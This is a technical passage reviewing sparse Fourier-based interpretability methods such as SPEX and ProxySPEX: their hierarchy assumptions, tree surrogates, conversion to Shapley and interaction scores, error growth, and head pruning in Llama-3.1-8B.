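For a prompt of 128 sentences, SPEX with 256 bins per hash queries the model 31,488 times. In two tests, ProxySPEX (Butler et al., NeurIPS 2025) predicted masked outputs as well as SPEX with roughly a tenth as many queries. It queries the model on random masks, fits boosted decision trees to the outputs and computes the trees' Fourier coefficients, without SPEX's designed masks or error-correcting code. The saving depends on an assumption about the model beyond sparsity and low order.

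### Hierarchy

The assumption is that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if a set of features has a large Fourier coefficient, its subsets tend to have large ones too. Known sets therefore reduce the information needed to find larger ones. Identifying one five-feature set among 512 features takes 38 bits. If one of its four-feature subsets is already on a list of 200 known sets, about 17 bits are enough, 8 to identify the known set and 9 to identify the feature to add.

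Butler and colleagues measure hierarchy with the direct subset rate. Take the k largest coefficients. For each set on this list, remove one feature at a time and record the share of the resulting smaller sets that are also on the list. The direct subset rate is the average of these shares, and the empty set counts as 1. In the paper's example, the list is ∅, {1}, {2} and {1,3}. Removing the only member of {1} or {2} leaves the empty set, which is on the list, so both score 1. The pair {1,3} scores 1/2, because {1} is on the list and {3} is not. The rate is

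(1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2)/4 = 7/8.

An appendix adds a looser measure, the staircase rate, which is the share of listed sets that can be built from the empty set by adding one feature at a time without leaving the list. The staircase rate is 1 in the example, since {1,3} can be built through {1}. The appendix also adds a stricter measure, the strong hierarchy rate, which is the share of listed sets whose subsets are all on the list. It is 3/4 in the example.

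To measure these rates on real models, Butler and colleagues took 20 inputs from a film-review task and an image-captioning task and ran SPEX until its surrogate reached an R² above 0.9. The direct subset rate was above 80% for every list length they tried. The staircase rate was close to 100%, and the strong hierarchy rate fell somewhat as the list grew.

The 80% figure is easier to reach than it sounds, because every single-feature coefficient scores 1 if the constant is on the list. A list of 200 that holds the constant and 159 single words would score 80% even if none of the larger interactions had a subset on it. The staircase and strong rates have the same weakness, so separate figures for pairs, triples and larger sets would be more informative. Also, neither of the two models, DistilBERT and CLIP (which matches images with captions), generates text.

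Hierarchy is still reasonable to expect, because a model that combines features in ANDs produces a perfect one. All 2^d Fourier coefficients of an AND of d features have the same size. The film-review surrogate comes close to a perfect hierarchy, with a coefficient for every pair within its three-word interaction of "never", "fails" and "impress" except "fails" with "impress". But a pure parity, such as two negations that cancel, has no hierarchy.

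### Fitting the trees

ProxySPEX has four steps.

1. Draw masks uniformly at random and query the model on them.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees that predict the output from the mask.
3. Compute the exact Fourier coefficients of the trees and keep only the largest, about 200.
4. Optionally, refit the values of these coefficients to the same outputs by regression, if cross-validation shows a smaller error.

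A decision tree splits the masks by whether they keep or hide a certain feature, splits each group again by another feature, and predicts the average output in each final group, or leaf. Gradient boosting fits one small tree, adds a fraction of its prediction to the total, fits the next tree to the remaining error, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of trees. Butler and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the number of trees (500, 1,000 or 5,000), their depth (3, 5 or unlimited) and the fraction (0.01 or 0.1).

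Trees find hierarchical interactions because they choose each split greedily. Consider the part 3·x2·x3 of the made-up function. Splitting all masks by feature i reduces the mean squared error by F({i})², which is 0.5625 for both feature 2 and feature 3. Suppose the tree splits by feature 2. Among the masks that keep feature 2, feature 3 now changes the output by 3, and splitting by it reduces the error in that group by 2.25. The tree therefore finds the pair through the coefficient on {2}. With 1,000 features, this takes about 3,000 comparisons of candidate splits, although there are 499,500 pairs.

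Random forests average many trees that are each fitted to the whole function, so if the function is a sum of ten separate interactions, each tree has to split on the features of all ten. Boosting can fit a different interaction with each tree. In simulations with ten random five-feature sets and all their subsets, boosted trees predicted far better than random forests, small neural networks and a LASSO on single features. They also predicted best on the film reviews.

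### From a tree to Fourier coefficients

Each tree has an exact Fourier expansion, which a short recursion computes from the leaves upwards. A leaf with value v has the single coefficient v on the empty set. At a node that splits by feature i, let L(S) be the coefficients of the branch where the mask hides i, and R(S) those of the branch where it keeps i. Then the node has the coefficients

F(S) = (L(S) + R(S))/2 and F(S ∪ {i}) = (L(S) − R(S))/2.

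The formula works because the parity pattern of feature i is +1 on the first branch and −1 on the second.

The tree for x2·x3 first splits on feature 2 and predicts 0 if the mask hides it. Otherwise, the tree splits on feature 3 and predicts 0 if the mask hides that feature and 1 if the mask keeps it.

| Node | ∅ | {2} | {3} | {2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf, feature 2 hidden | 0 | – | – | – |
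| Split by 3, feature 2 kept | (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2 | – | (0 − 1)/2 = −1/2 | – |
| Root, split by 2 | (0 + 1/2)/2 = 1/4 | (0 − 1/2)/2 = −1/4 | (0 − 1/2)/2 = −1/4 | (0 + 1/2)/2 = 1/4 |

These are the four coefficients of an AND of two features. The full spectrum of the made-up function is 3 times these coefficients plus those of a second tree for 2·x1, which are 1 on the empty set and −1 on {1}.

A tree of depth 5 has up to 32 leaves, and each leaf can contribute to 32 coefficients, so 1,000 such trees could produce about a million. Most of them are tiny. Butler and colleagues found that keeping about 200 barely reduced R² on film reviews and image captions. On reviews of 256 to 512 words, 200 terms are too few to give every word its own coefficient, so the surrogate leaves out some words. Thies and colleagues propose a rival method that computes interaction scores directly from the trees. They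 object that the computation in the Fourier step grows as 4^depth and that truncation makes the scores less accurate.

Because trees describe everything with AND-like regions, the surrogate tends to be hierarchical even when the model is not. Hierarchy in ProxySPEX's output is therefore not evidence that the model is hierarchical. Only an independent method such as SPEX can provide that evidence.

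### Results on four datasets

Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with SPEX and with a LASSO that uses only single features. The inputs were 20 film reviews of 256 to 512 words, 50 HotpotQA prompts of 64 to 128 sentences, 50 DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, and 50 captioned images from MS-COCO. Each captioned image had 60 to 85 features, made up of 48 patches and the words of the caption. For these images, the value function was CLIP's contrastive loss, which measures how well CLIP matches each image with its own caption.

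Each method had a budget of 2, 4, 6 or 8 times n·log2(n) masks. The last column of the table shows how many bins per hash SPEX could use with the largest budget if it kept its three hashes and its five-error code.

| Features | 2·n·log2(n) | 4·n·log2(n) | 6·n·log2(n) | 8·n·log2(n) | SPEX with 256 bins | Affordable bins per hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 768 | 1,536 | 2,304 | 3,072 | 27,648 | 16 |
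| 128 | 1,792 | 3,584 | 5,376 | 7,168 | 31,488 | 32 |
| 256 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 12,288 | 16,384 | 35,328 | 64 |
| 512 | 9,216 | 18,432 | 27,648 | 36,864 | 39,168 | 128 |

ProxySPEX predicted the outputs for 1,000 new masks per input better than the LASSO, even with few queries. Its advantage grew with the number of queries because the LASSO stopped improving. On average, it improved on methods that give each feature a single score by about 15% to 25%.

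SPEX was competitive with the LASSO only at the larger budgets. In the removal test, it beat the LASSO only on the film reviews, even with 8·n·log2(n) masks. The table suggests that peeling recovers too few coefficients. With 128 features and 32 bins per hash, it can recover at most about 79 under ideal conditions, while a LASSO can give each of the 128 features its own coefficient.

The claim that ProxySPEX needs ten times fewer queries comes from a comparison at equal R² on the film reviews and the image captions. The conference poster by Butler and colleagues shows reductions of 12.8, 10.6 and 8.6 times for the reviews and 8.9, 9.0 and 6.7 times for the captions. "About ten" is accurate for the reviews and slightly high for the captions. Both models are small by current standards. For generative models, the evidence is only that ProxySPEX does better with the same number of queries.

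The total time fell by a smaller factor, about 3 with DistilBERT and 5 with CLIP, because fitting and tuning the trees takes longer than decoding in SPEX. If SPEX spent nearly all its time on queries and ProxySPEX made a tenth as many, then ProxySPEX spent about 70% of its time with DistilBERT on the trees. With a large language model, queries would take most of the time, so the saving in time should approach the saving in queries.

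### Why n·log(n)?

The budget rule comes from the compressed-sensing bounds, which grow roughly as s·d·log(n) for s interactions of up to d features. Butler and colleagues assume that s is proportional to n. Dropping the constant d then gives n·log(n).

They call this a heuristic, and neither step is rigorous. A prompt with twice as many words does not necessarily have twice as many interactions. The theory also concerns an optimization over all candidate parities, whereas ProxySPEX fits trees greedily, a procedure with no comparable guarantee. The rule makes inputs of different lengths roughly comparable, but it does not predict how many queries a given prompt needs.

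The tenfold saving also can't be assumed for longer inputs. At 1,000 features, 8·n·log2(n) is about 79,700 masks, whereas SPEX with 256 bins makes 43,008 queries. SPEX would need more bins if the number of interactions grew with the input, so either method could need fewer model calls. The longest inputs in the ProxySPEX experiments had 512 features.

### Interactions without subsets

Butler and colleagues built a function on which boosted trees do badly. They drew ten sets of five features at random and summed the parities of these sets, each multiplied by a random coefficient between −1 and 1. The function has only ten nonzero coefficients, all of order five. No smaller subset of these sets has a nonzero coefficient, so the direct subset rate is 0.

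Splitting on one, two, three or four members of a five-way parity leaves the average output the same on both sides of each split, so only the fifth split reduces the error. Until then, a greedy tree chooses features based on random variation in the sample. With 100 features, the chance that the first four splits along a path all fall on members of a given five-way set is about one in 780,000.

Lower-order interactions are less of a problem. With a pure two-way parity, one random split in fifty falls on one of the two variables, and the other then shows a clear effect in both branches. An ensemble of a thousand trees makes enough random splits to find such pairs fairly often. The trees are most likely to miss interactions of order four or five that have no lower-order effects.

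ProxySPEX misses high-order interactions whose subsets are weak. SPEX does not, because its decoder identifies each set from its own sign pattern, but it misses high-order interactions when the outputs are noisy. A low R² on new masks would reveal either failure, but not which interactions are missing.

### Other surrogates

Any regression method can replace the trees if the interactions can be computed from the fitted model. The simplest is a linear model with an explicit term for every pair or triple. Thies and colleagues found it competitive with boosted trees and sometimes better, but the computation it requires rises steeply with the number of features. They warn that comparisons on tabular data may favour trees, because the models under study are often boosted trees. Their tests on transformers and other models address this concern.

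*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) fits a chain of small linked tables of numbers. The computation needed to get single-feature and pairwise scores from this chain grows only polynomially in the size of the links. On standard tabular datasets, the method was 25 to 1,000 times faster than a regression-based estimator of comparable accuracy. The speedup comes from reduced computation, which matters less when model queries take up nearly all the running time.

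A more unusual candidate is TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on artificial tables. Given the masks and their outputs as input, it predicts the output for a new mask without further training. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested it on random functions with a few Fourier terms of order three or less.

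| Test | Features | Terms | Training masks | Noise (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little data | 10 | 3 | 20 to 500 | 0.5 |
| Noise | 8 | 3 | 300 | 0.1 to 2.0 |
| Extreme sparsity | 15 | 1 to 3 | 400 | 0.3 |

TabPFN performed strongly in all three tests, most clearly in the last. The other models were ridge regression, a random forest, nearest neighbours and an explainable boosting machine, which adds up boosted functions of single features and some pairs of features. The comparison did not include gradient-boosted trees of the kind ProxySPEX uses.

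The second test is weak evidence for sparse recovery. Eight features have only 256 masks, and 300 random draws cover about 69% of them, so a method can do well largely by averaging repeated measurements. The third test is much harder because it has 15 features, and the training masks cover barely 1% of the possible ones. But the list of terms always includes the constant, and the description suggests that the constant counts as one of the one to three terms. If so, the functions contained at most two interactions.

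The result is still interesting because the terms were at random positions, without their subsets. Greedy trees have trouble with such functions, although less at order three or lower than with five-way parities. Comparing TabPFN directly with boosted trees on the ten five-way parities would show whether it succeeds where greedy trees have trouble.

Two practical obstacles remain. First, TabPFN-2 accepts up to 10,000 samples and 500 features, but the largest budget for 256 features is 16,384 masks. Version 2.5 raises the limits to 50,000 samples and 2,000 features. Second, TabPFN has no simple formula from which to compute coefficients. Jia and colleagues addressed this by running SPEX on TabPFN itself, with 500 queries per data point, to choose interactions for simpler models on 79 tabular datasets. The simpler models performed better with these interactions than with those chosen by two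 standard selection methods. However, all the tables had fewer than ten features, so at most 512 masks would give the exact answer, only slightly more than the 500 queries used.

The same trick could work on language models. An explainer would query the language model a few thousand times, give the results to TabPFN, and then run SPEX on TabPFN as often as needed. *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026) reports that TabPFN worked as a surrogate on 12 feature-selection problems, which is mildly encouraging because their inputs are also strings of zeros and ones.

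Another way to save is to query a cheaper model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, compute explanations on a cheap model in place of the expensive one. This works only where the two models behave alike, and SPEX gave different explanations for GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.2-3B on the altered trolley problem.

### Choosing masks in the light of earlier results

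ProxySPEX chooses its masks at random, without using any model outputs. Butler and colleagues mention adaptive masks only as future work, and the adaptive algorithms of Erginbas and colleagues assume exact outputs.

Suppose a first batch of masks shows that only 50 of 512 words affect the answer. Later masks could vary those 50 and keep the other 462 in place, and 8·n·log2(n) would fall from 36,864 to about 2,260 calls. The first batch also requires model calls, and a word that acts only through a pure parity would look irrelevant in it. The coefficients would also describe the model with the 462 words always present. This makes no difference if those words have no effect, and otherwise it brings the masked prompts closer to the original one.

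### The largest model so far

The largest language model with published results from either SPEX or ProxySPEX appears to be GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024 without disclosing its size. Kang and colleagues used SPEX on it for a single prompt, the altered trolley problem. The largest model used with ProxySPEX is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with its attention heads as the features. It is unclear which model was used for the question-answering prompts, because the paper's main text names 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama, while the appendix names Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a slightly newer model, at reduced precision.

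In their 2026 overview, Butler and colleagues add a test of the trolley explanation. Replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect on GPT-4o mini's answers, but replacing all four words in the interaction that SPEX had found reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. This result supports the interaction much more strongly than its coefficient alone, although changing only the other two words, "pulling" and "lever", would be a useful control.

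## How are the recovered coefficients turned into Shapley values and interaction scores?

A surrogate from SPEX or ProxySPEX is a formula that approximates the model's output on any mask, but people who explain models often want one score for each feature or pair. Cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a joint payoff among players, supplies several such scores. Each is a weighted sum of Fourier coefficients, so computing it from the surrogate requires no more model calls.

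### The scores

- The Shapley value of a feature is the average change in the output when the feature joins those already kept, over all orders in which the features could be added one at a time.
- The Banzhaf value is the average of the same change over all masks of the other features, each equally likely.
- The Shapley interaction index and the Banzhaf interaction index average the joint effect of a set of features in the same two ways.
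- The Shapley–Taylor index of order ℓ gives each set smaller than ℓ its Möbius coefficient. It splits every coefficient of order ℓ or more equally among the sets of size ℓ inside it.
- The Faith-Banzhaf index of order ℓ consists of the coefficients of the best formula in ANDs of at most ℓ features, judged by squared error over all masks.
- The Faith-Shapley index does the same but gives more weight to masks that keep very few features or nearly all of them.

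SHAP is the Shapley value applied to model predictions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) proposed SHAP and defined f(S) as the model's expected output given the kept features, whereas SPEX replaces the removed features with a placeholder. The formulas below hold for either choice of f, but the scores can differ.

### One derivation for three scores

Fix a background, meaning a mask of the features outside S, and consider the parity pattern of a set T. Keeping a feature of T turns its factor in the pattern from +1 to −1, a change of −2. If T contains all of S, the joint effect of S on the pattern is therefore (−2)^|S| times the parity of the remaining features of T in the background. If S has a member outside T, the effect is zero. Adding up all the terms of f gives

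effect of S = (−2)^|S| · Σ F(T) · (parity of T∖S in the background), summed over all T ⊇ S.

The Möbius coefficient uses the empty background, where every parity is +1:

I(S) = (−2)^|S| · Σ F(T), summed over all T ⊇ S.

The Banzhaf interaction index averages over all backgrounds. The parity of any nonempty set averages to zero, so only the T = S term remains and the index is (−2)^|S|·F(S).

For the Shapley versions, give every feature a random arrival time between 0 and 1, which produces every order equally often. If S arrives at time p, each other feature is already there with probability p, and the parity of r such features averages (1 − 2p)^r. Averaging over p gives 1/(r+1) when r is even and 0 when r is odd. The Shapley interaction index is therefore

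(−2)^|S| · Σ F(T)/(|T| − |S| + 1), summed over the T ⊇ S for which |T| − |S| is even,

and the Shapley value of feature i is

−2 · Σ F(T)/|T|, summed over the odd-sized sets T that contain i.

In an appendix to *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues derive the same formulas through the Möbius coefficients. They also derive Faith-Banzhaf scores. Because parities are orthogonal, the best approximation of order ℓ keeps the Fourier coefficients up to order ℓ, and the Möbius conversion then rewrites it in terms of ANDs.

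### Why even sets drop out

Reversing an order of arrival makes feature i join exactly the features that used to come after it. If T is an even-sized set containing i, it has an odd number of other members, so an odd number of them come before i in one order and an even number in the other. Adding i changes T's term by +2F(T) in the odd case and −2F(T) in the even case, so the changes cancel.

Shapley values can therefore miss strong effects. In the earlier example of two negating words, the sentiment score is +1 with neither word present, and each word reverses its sign. The word added first lowers the score by 2 and the other raises it by 2, so averaging over both orders gives each word a Shapley value of 0. Yet deleting either word from the full sentence flips the score, and the pair's interaction index is 4.

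*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* uses the cancellation in a method called OddSHAP. It queries each mask together with its complement and fits boosted trees to the outputs. It uses the trees to pick out promising odd-sized interactions, then fits a weighted regression that contains only odd-sized parities. The paper proves that this regression returns the exact Shapley values when fitted over all masks. Dropping the even terms leaves fewer coefficients to estimate from the same queries. When there are too few queries for a regression, the method returns the Shapley values of the trees.

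An AND basis doesn't allow this saving, because an AND of two features is neither odd nor even.

### The running example

For f = 2·x1 + 3·x2·x3, the Fourier coefficients are −1 on {1}, −0.75 on {2} and on {3}, and 0.75 on {2,3}. The Shapley value splits each Möbius coefficient equally among the members of its set.

| Feature | From Fourier coefficients | From Möbius coefficients | Shapley value |
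|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 · (−1) | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | −2 · (−0.75) | 3/2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −2 · (−0.75) | 3/2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley values add up to 5, the difference between the model's outputs on the full and empty inputs. The Fourier calculation doesn't use the pair's coefficient of 0.75, but the pair's interaction still affects the values, because the coefficients of {2} and {3} would be zero without it.

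The table shows the scores computed from the seven-term surrogate for the film review "Her acting never fails to impress", with ℓ = 2 for the last three rows. The scores differ because the surrogate has a third-order term.

| Score | never | impress | never, fails | never, impress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius | 0.70 | 3.74 | −1.08 | −6.00 |
| Banzhaf | −0.90 | 0.74 | 2.80 | −2.12 |
| Shapley | −0.25 | 1.39 | 2.80 | −2.12 |
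| Shapley–Taylor | 0.70 | 3.74 | 1.51 | −3.41 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | −1.24 | 1.80 | 2.80 | −2.12 |
| Faith-Shapley | −0.59 | 2.45 | 2.80 | −2.12 |

All of these are correct conversions of the same formula, but the score for "never" ranges from −1.24 to 0.70. Deleting "never" from the intact sentence lowers the surrogate's output by 1.38, and none of the scores matches that effect. Every score in the table also depends on sentences with other words missing.

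The surrogate's Shapley value for "fails" is −0.57, so "never" and "fails" both have negative values, whereas Kang and colleagues show positive SHAP scores for both. They may have computed SHAP on the classifier itself, which the surrogate only approximates. The Shapley value of "never" is also a sum of large terms that nearly cancel (0.70 − 0.54 − 3.00 + 2.59), so modest errors could change its sign.

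### Misprints

The summary table in *SPEX* omits the factor −2 from the Shapley formula, although the appendix includes it. On the running example, the table's formula gives −1, −0.75, −0.75 and 0, which are half the correct values with the sign flipped. The appendix has a smaller error in the first line of its derivation of the Shapley interaction index, where I(S) appears inside the sum instead of I(T), but the next line is correct.

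*ProxySPEX* has its own conversion table. Copying a formula from any such table is risky, but the formula can be tested quickly on the running example, where the Banzhaf interaction of {2,3} must equal 4 · 0.75 = 3.

### How errors grow

The factor (−2)^|T| magnifies errors as well as signals. At order five it makes them 32 times as large, so an error of 0.02 in a Fourier coefficient becomes 0.64 in the Banzhaf interaction. *CUBE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rule for squared errors, which grow by a factor of 4^|T|, or 1,024 at order five.

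The relative error of that one interaction stays the same, because the coefficient grows by the same factor. But the scaling distorts comparisons between sets of different sizes. A spurious fifth-order coefficient of 0.05 becomes an interaction of size 1.6, which is larger than the Banzhaf value of size 1 produced by a real single-feature coefficient of 0.5. Sorting interactions by Banzhaf score can therefore fill the top of the list with high-order noise that the Fourier ranking would have left at the bottom.

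A Möbius coefficient also accumulates errors from the Fourier coefficients of all larger sets that contain its set. Suppose a feature has a Fourier coefficient of its own and belongs to nine triples with nonzero coefficients, and each of these ten coefficients has an independent error of 0.02. The error in the feature's Möbius coefficient is then 2 · 0.02 · √10, or about 0.13. The Shapley value divides the triples' coefficients by 3, which reduces the error to about 0.06. The Banzhaf value uses only the feature's own Fourier coefficient, so its error is 0.04.

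CUBE, which makes no sparsity assumption, estimates Banzhaf values and pairwise interactions from balanced sets of masks. Each mask comes with its complement, so single-feature and other odd-order effects cancel exactly out of the pairwise estimates. With 1,024 queries, enough for up to 511 features, the worst-case error of a pairwise interaction is about 0.18 times the square root of the sum of squares of the remaining even-order coefficients. That is precise enough for a pair chosen in advance, but 511 features have 130,305 pairs, and the largest of that many errors would be several times as big. On the tabular models that Kim and colleagues tested, CUBE generally beat several sampling methods, although second-order Faith-Banzhaf had the lowest average error at the largest query budgets.

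Leaving out small coefficients also causes error. *SHAP values through General Fourier Representations* (2025) proves that SHAP values change little if the truncated function is close to the full one in root-mean-square distance over the input distribution. This guarantee can be weak when that distribution consists of random masks. Suppose a model adds 10 to its output only when all of 20 features are present. A surrogate that misses this interaction has a root-mean-square error of 0.01, too small to show up in R², but each of its 20 Shapley values is wrong by 0.5.

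Shapley values and random masking weight inputs differently. A Shapley value averages a feature's effect over sets of other kept features, with the same total weight on each set size. With 1,000 features, about four fifths of the weight falls on sets of fewer than 400 features or more than 600. Random half-masking practically never produces such sets, so a surrogate fitted to half-masked prompts has to extrapolate to them. This is reasonable only because the surrogate has low-order structure.

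A researcher can partly check the surrogate's Shapley values with two extra queries to the model, one on the full input and one on the empty input. The values sum to the difference between the surrogate's predictions for these inputs, and the researcher can compare that sum with the difference between the model's actual outputs. A large gap proves that some of the values are wrong, though individual values can be wrong even when the two differences agree.

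### Why SHAP has a negative R²

In Kang and colleagues' tests on film reviews, SHAP's average R² fell from 0.62 for the shortest reviews to −17.31 for those of 1,024 to 2,047 words. LIME and Banzhaf values both reached 0.59 on those longer reviews. Some interaction scores did worse than SHAP, with third-order Shapley–Taylor at −710.85 on reviews of 16 to 31 words and second-order Faith-Shapley at −19.14 on the shortest HotpotQA prompts. Second-order Faith-Banzhaf reached 0.63 on the same prompts.

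These figures come from predicting the model's output by adding up the scores of the kept features. Shapley values divide the difference between the model's outputs on the full and empty inputs among the features, but their definition doesn't require the partial sums to match the model's output on partially masked inputs.

The running example shows a mild form of this effect. The Shapley predictor is 2·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1.5·x3, with an R² of 0.58. The best additive fit has the same three weights plus a constant of −0.75 and reaches 0.79. The constant accounts for the whole difference, but including it would make the formula wrong on the empty input.

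The gap is extreme for an OR. Suppose any one of ten words is enough to settle the answer, so f is 1 unless all ten are masked. By symmetry, each word has a Shapley value of exactly 0.1. These values are correct, but the predictor gives 0.5 when five words remain, where the true output is 1. Its R² over random masks is about −280 because the true output almost never varies.

For the longest reviews, an R² of −17.31 means the squared error was about 18 times the variance of the output. On random masks, the Shapley prediction averages halfway between the model's outputs on the empty and full inputs. If the model's average output were a little over four standard deviations from that midpoint, the offset alone would explain an error this large.

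Estimation error probably also contributed, because Kang and colleagues estimated SHAP with KernelSHAP, which has to fit more than a thousand scores at once. If each of 1,500 scores were off by a tenth of a standard deviation, R² would drop by almost 4, even if the errors summed to zero. A negative R² shows that Shapley values are unsuitable for predicting the model's output when half of its input is missing, but it doesn't show whether the values themselves are accurate.

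### One transform, many explanations

The conversion formulas are most useful when one set of coefficients can serve many explanations. Suppose a sparse transform has recovered a fixed model's Fourier coefficients over all possible inputs, each made up of n yes-or-no attributes. When one input is explained against a reference input, only the set D of attributes on which they differ can matter. The parity on a set T of attributes reduces to a parity on T∩D, with a sign that depends on the reference input, and the Shapley formula applies as before. With 500 coefficients, each explanation takes one pass through 500 numbers and no model calls.

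Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2025) take this approach in *SHAP Values via Sparse Fourier Representation*, and ProxySPEX uses their procedure for extracting Fourier coefficients from decision trees. SHAP zero applies the idea to models of biological sequences, where each position can hold one of several letters, so it needs the q-ary version of the transform. Biologists may want explanations for thousands of sequences from one model. If the transform took 500,000 model evaluations and a sampling method took 5,000 per sequence, the transform would take fewer evaluations in total for more than 100 sequences.

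This scheme doesn't fit language models well because every prompt has its own words and therefore its own value function. The coefficients recovered for one prompt provide no information about those for the next.

Mohammadi, Tiddi and Ten Teije (2025), in *Unlocking the Game*, start from the Möbius transform instead. They estimate the value function as a sum of ANDs and compute the Shapley values from it in linear time. Their algorithm handles the full sum, which has exponentially many terms, in polynomial time. They argue that many estimators treat the value function as additive, which limits what those estimators can reveal about interactions.

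shapiq's *MoebiusConverter*, part of an open-source Python library, takes a sparse list of Möbius coefficients and returns exact Shapley, Shapley–Taylor or Faith-Shapley interactions. It can also adjust Shapley interactions so that they add up to the difference between the full and the empty input, which the plain index doesn't do. The documentation describes the conversion as much faster than exact computation when the list is sparse. For a surrogate of 200 parities of order five or less, the list has at most 6,400 ANDs, so the conversion is trivial next to the model calls.

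### Residual correction

All these conversions are exact for the surrogate, but any difference between the surrogate and the model carries over into the scores. Thies and colleagues try to correct this error in ProxySHAP. Like ProxySPEX, it fits boosted trees to masked outputs, but it samples masks so that every number of kept features is equally likely, which suits the Shapley weights. It computes the scores directly from the trees, without a Fourier step.

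The repair uses the fact that all these scores are linear in f, so that

score of f = score of the trees + score of (f − trees).

The trees provide the first part exactly, but the second part, the score of the residual, must be estimated from the sampled masks. Suppose the trees have learned 2·x1 + 2.4·x2·x3 for the running example. This gives features 2 and 3 a Shapley value of 1.2 each. The residual is 0.6·x2·x3, which adds 0.3 to each and restores the correct 1.5.

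Without the correction, the estimates converge to the scores of the trees, so they can stay wrong however many masks the method queries. With it, they become exact once the sample includes all 2^n masks. Thies and colleagues estimate the residual by maximum sample reuse, in which each recorded output contributes to the estimate of every score with its own sign and weight. The variance of this estimate depends on the squared size of the function, so it is much smaller for a residual than for the model's raw output.

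For interactions the variance can still be too large. With 100 features, the mask that keeps only a given pair appears about once in 500,000 draws, and its output then gets a weight of 5,050. Thies and colleagues prove that, with n features and m masks, the variance grows at most like log n / m for single features and like n^(k−1) / m for Shapley interactions of order k ≥ 2. For triples, n^(k−1) is 900 with 30 features, 10,000 with 100 and a million with 1,000. The theorem assumes that the masks for the correction are independent of the trees, but in practice the method uses the same masks for both, which gave better results.

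Their advice is to correct interactions mainly below 30 features, or when the number of masks is far above n^(k−1). The tests bear this out:

- The correction reliably improved Shapley values for single features.
- It greatly reduced the error for pairs in small problems as the number of masks grew.
- On the Splice dataset, with 60 features, it made the interaction estimates worse.
- On CLIP, with about 60 to 72 features, it took ten times as long and did not improve the explanations.

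Thies and colleagues measured accuracy by the summed squared error divided by the summed squares of the true scores. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP generally had lower errors than ProxySPEX and the regression method KernelSHAP-IQ, often by several orders of magnitude. Reading scores directly off the trees was between 2 and more than 10,000 times faster than going through Fourier coefficients, except for third-order scores from trees of depth three, where the Fourier route was sometimes slightly faster. The speedup applies only to the conversion, so the difference in total time shrank as Thies and colleagues assumed slower model calls, up to 100 milliseconds each.

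The comparison provides little evidence about long prompts. Computing the true scores requires either evaluating every mask, which Thies and colleagues did for up to 25 features, or a model with a special structure. All three datasets with more than 1,000 features therefore use boosted trees as the model to be explained, so the possible bias towards tree surrogates applies to all of them. Thies and colleagues had no true scores for CLIP, so they used measures of faithfulness instead. One of these is an R² that divides by the mean square of the output instead of its variance. Always predicting 1.75 for the running example would score 0.53 on this measure but 0 on the R² in *SPEX*, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

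## Do the methods work on attention heads and training examples?

The recovery methods don't require the features to be words. The features can also be attention heads, the small units in each layer of a language model that move information between positions in the text. A mask then specifies which heads stay active, and f(S) is the model's output with only those heads active.

### Ablation as masking

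Ablation removes a component's contribution during a run, usually by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many inputs. Activation patching instead inserts the output that the same component produced on a different input.

These operations differ, and their results can disagree. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) found a clear gap between the two effects in all five of its test cases. Replacing an output with zeros is an especially severe change because the model never learned to work with a head that outputs only zeros. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) warns that using zeros can produce more extreme responses than using an average or a patched value. As with masked words, the choice of replacement can change which interactions a method finds.

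### Pruning heads in Llama

Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX, which fits boosted trees to a model's outputs under random masking, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. They studied three layers at a time (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32), so each experiment had 96 heads as features. They tested the model on the 231 multiple-choice questions on high-school US history in the MMLU benchmark. The value function was the share of the first 120 questions that the model answered correctly, and the other 111 were used as a test set.

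For each group of layers, they drew 5,000 random subsets of heads, each keeping half of the heads on average. For each subset, they set the outputs of the other heads to zero and multiplied each layer's combined output by 32 divided by the number of heads kept in that layer. One evaluation on all 120 questions took about 1.7 seconds on a single GPU, so each group of layers took about two and a half hours. The budget of 5,000 subsets is about 7.9·n·log2(n), close to the largest they used for text.

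They then searched for the subset of heads of a given size that the surrogate predicted would be most accurate. They compared it with the subset chosen by a LASSO that gives each head a single effect, and with the best of 5,000 random subsets of the same size. ProxySPEX had the highest test accuracy in all three groups of layers, whether they kept 50%, 66% or 83% of the heads. The poster by Butler and colleagues lists the gains without naming the baseline. The poster also divides the surrogate's spectral energy, the sum of its squared Fourier coefficients, into three parts.

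| Layers | Gain in test accuracy, over three pruning levels | Energy of single heads | Energy of interactions within a layer | Energy of interactions across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 2% to 11% | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 14–16 | 1% to 6% | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| 30–32 | 1% to 3% | 51% | 39% | 10% |

Six of the nine gains are 4% or less, which is at most about four of the 111 test questions, so they could come from the choice of questions. All nine gains are positive, which is encouraging, but they aren't independent because they were measured on the same questions.

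The random baseline is also weak. It tries only 5,000 of the about 6 × 10^27 ways to keep 48 of 96 heads, and part of the best one's score is luck on the 120 questions used to select it. The LASSO is the more informative comparison.

### Why do heads in the same layer interact?

The study's most interesting result is the increase in within-layer interactions from early to late layers. About a third of the 4,560 pairs of heads lie within a single layer. Within-layer interactions account for 40% of the interaction energy in layers 1–3, not far from their share of the pairs, but 80% in layers 30–32.

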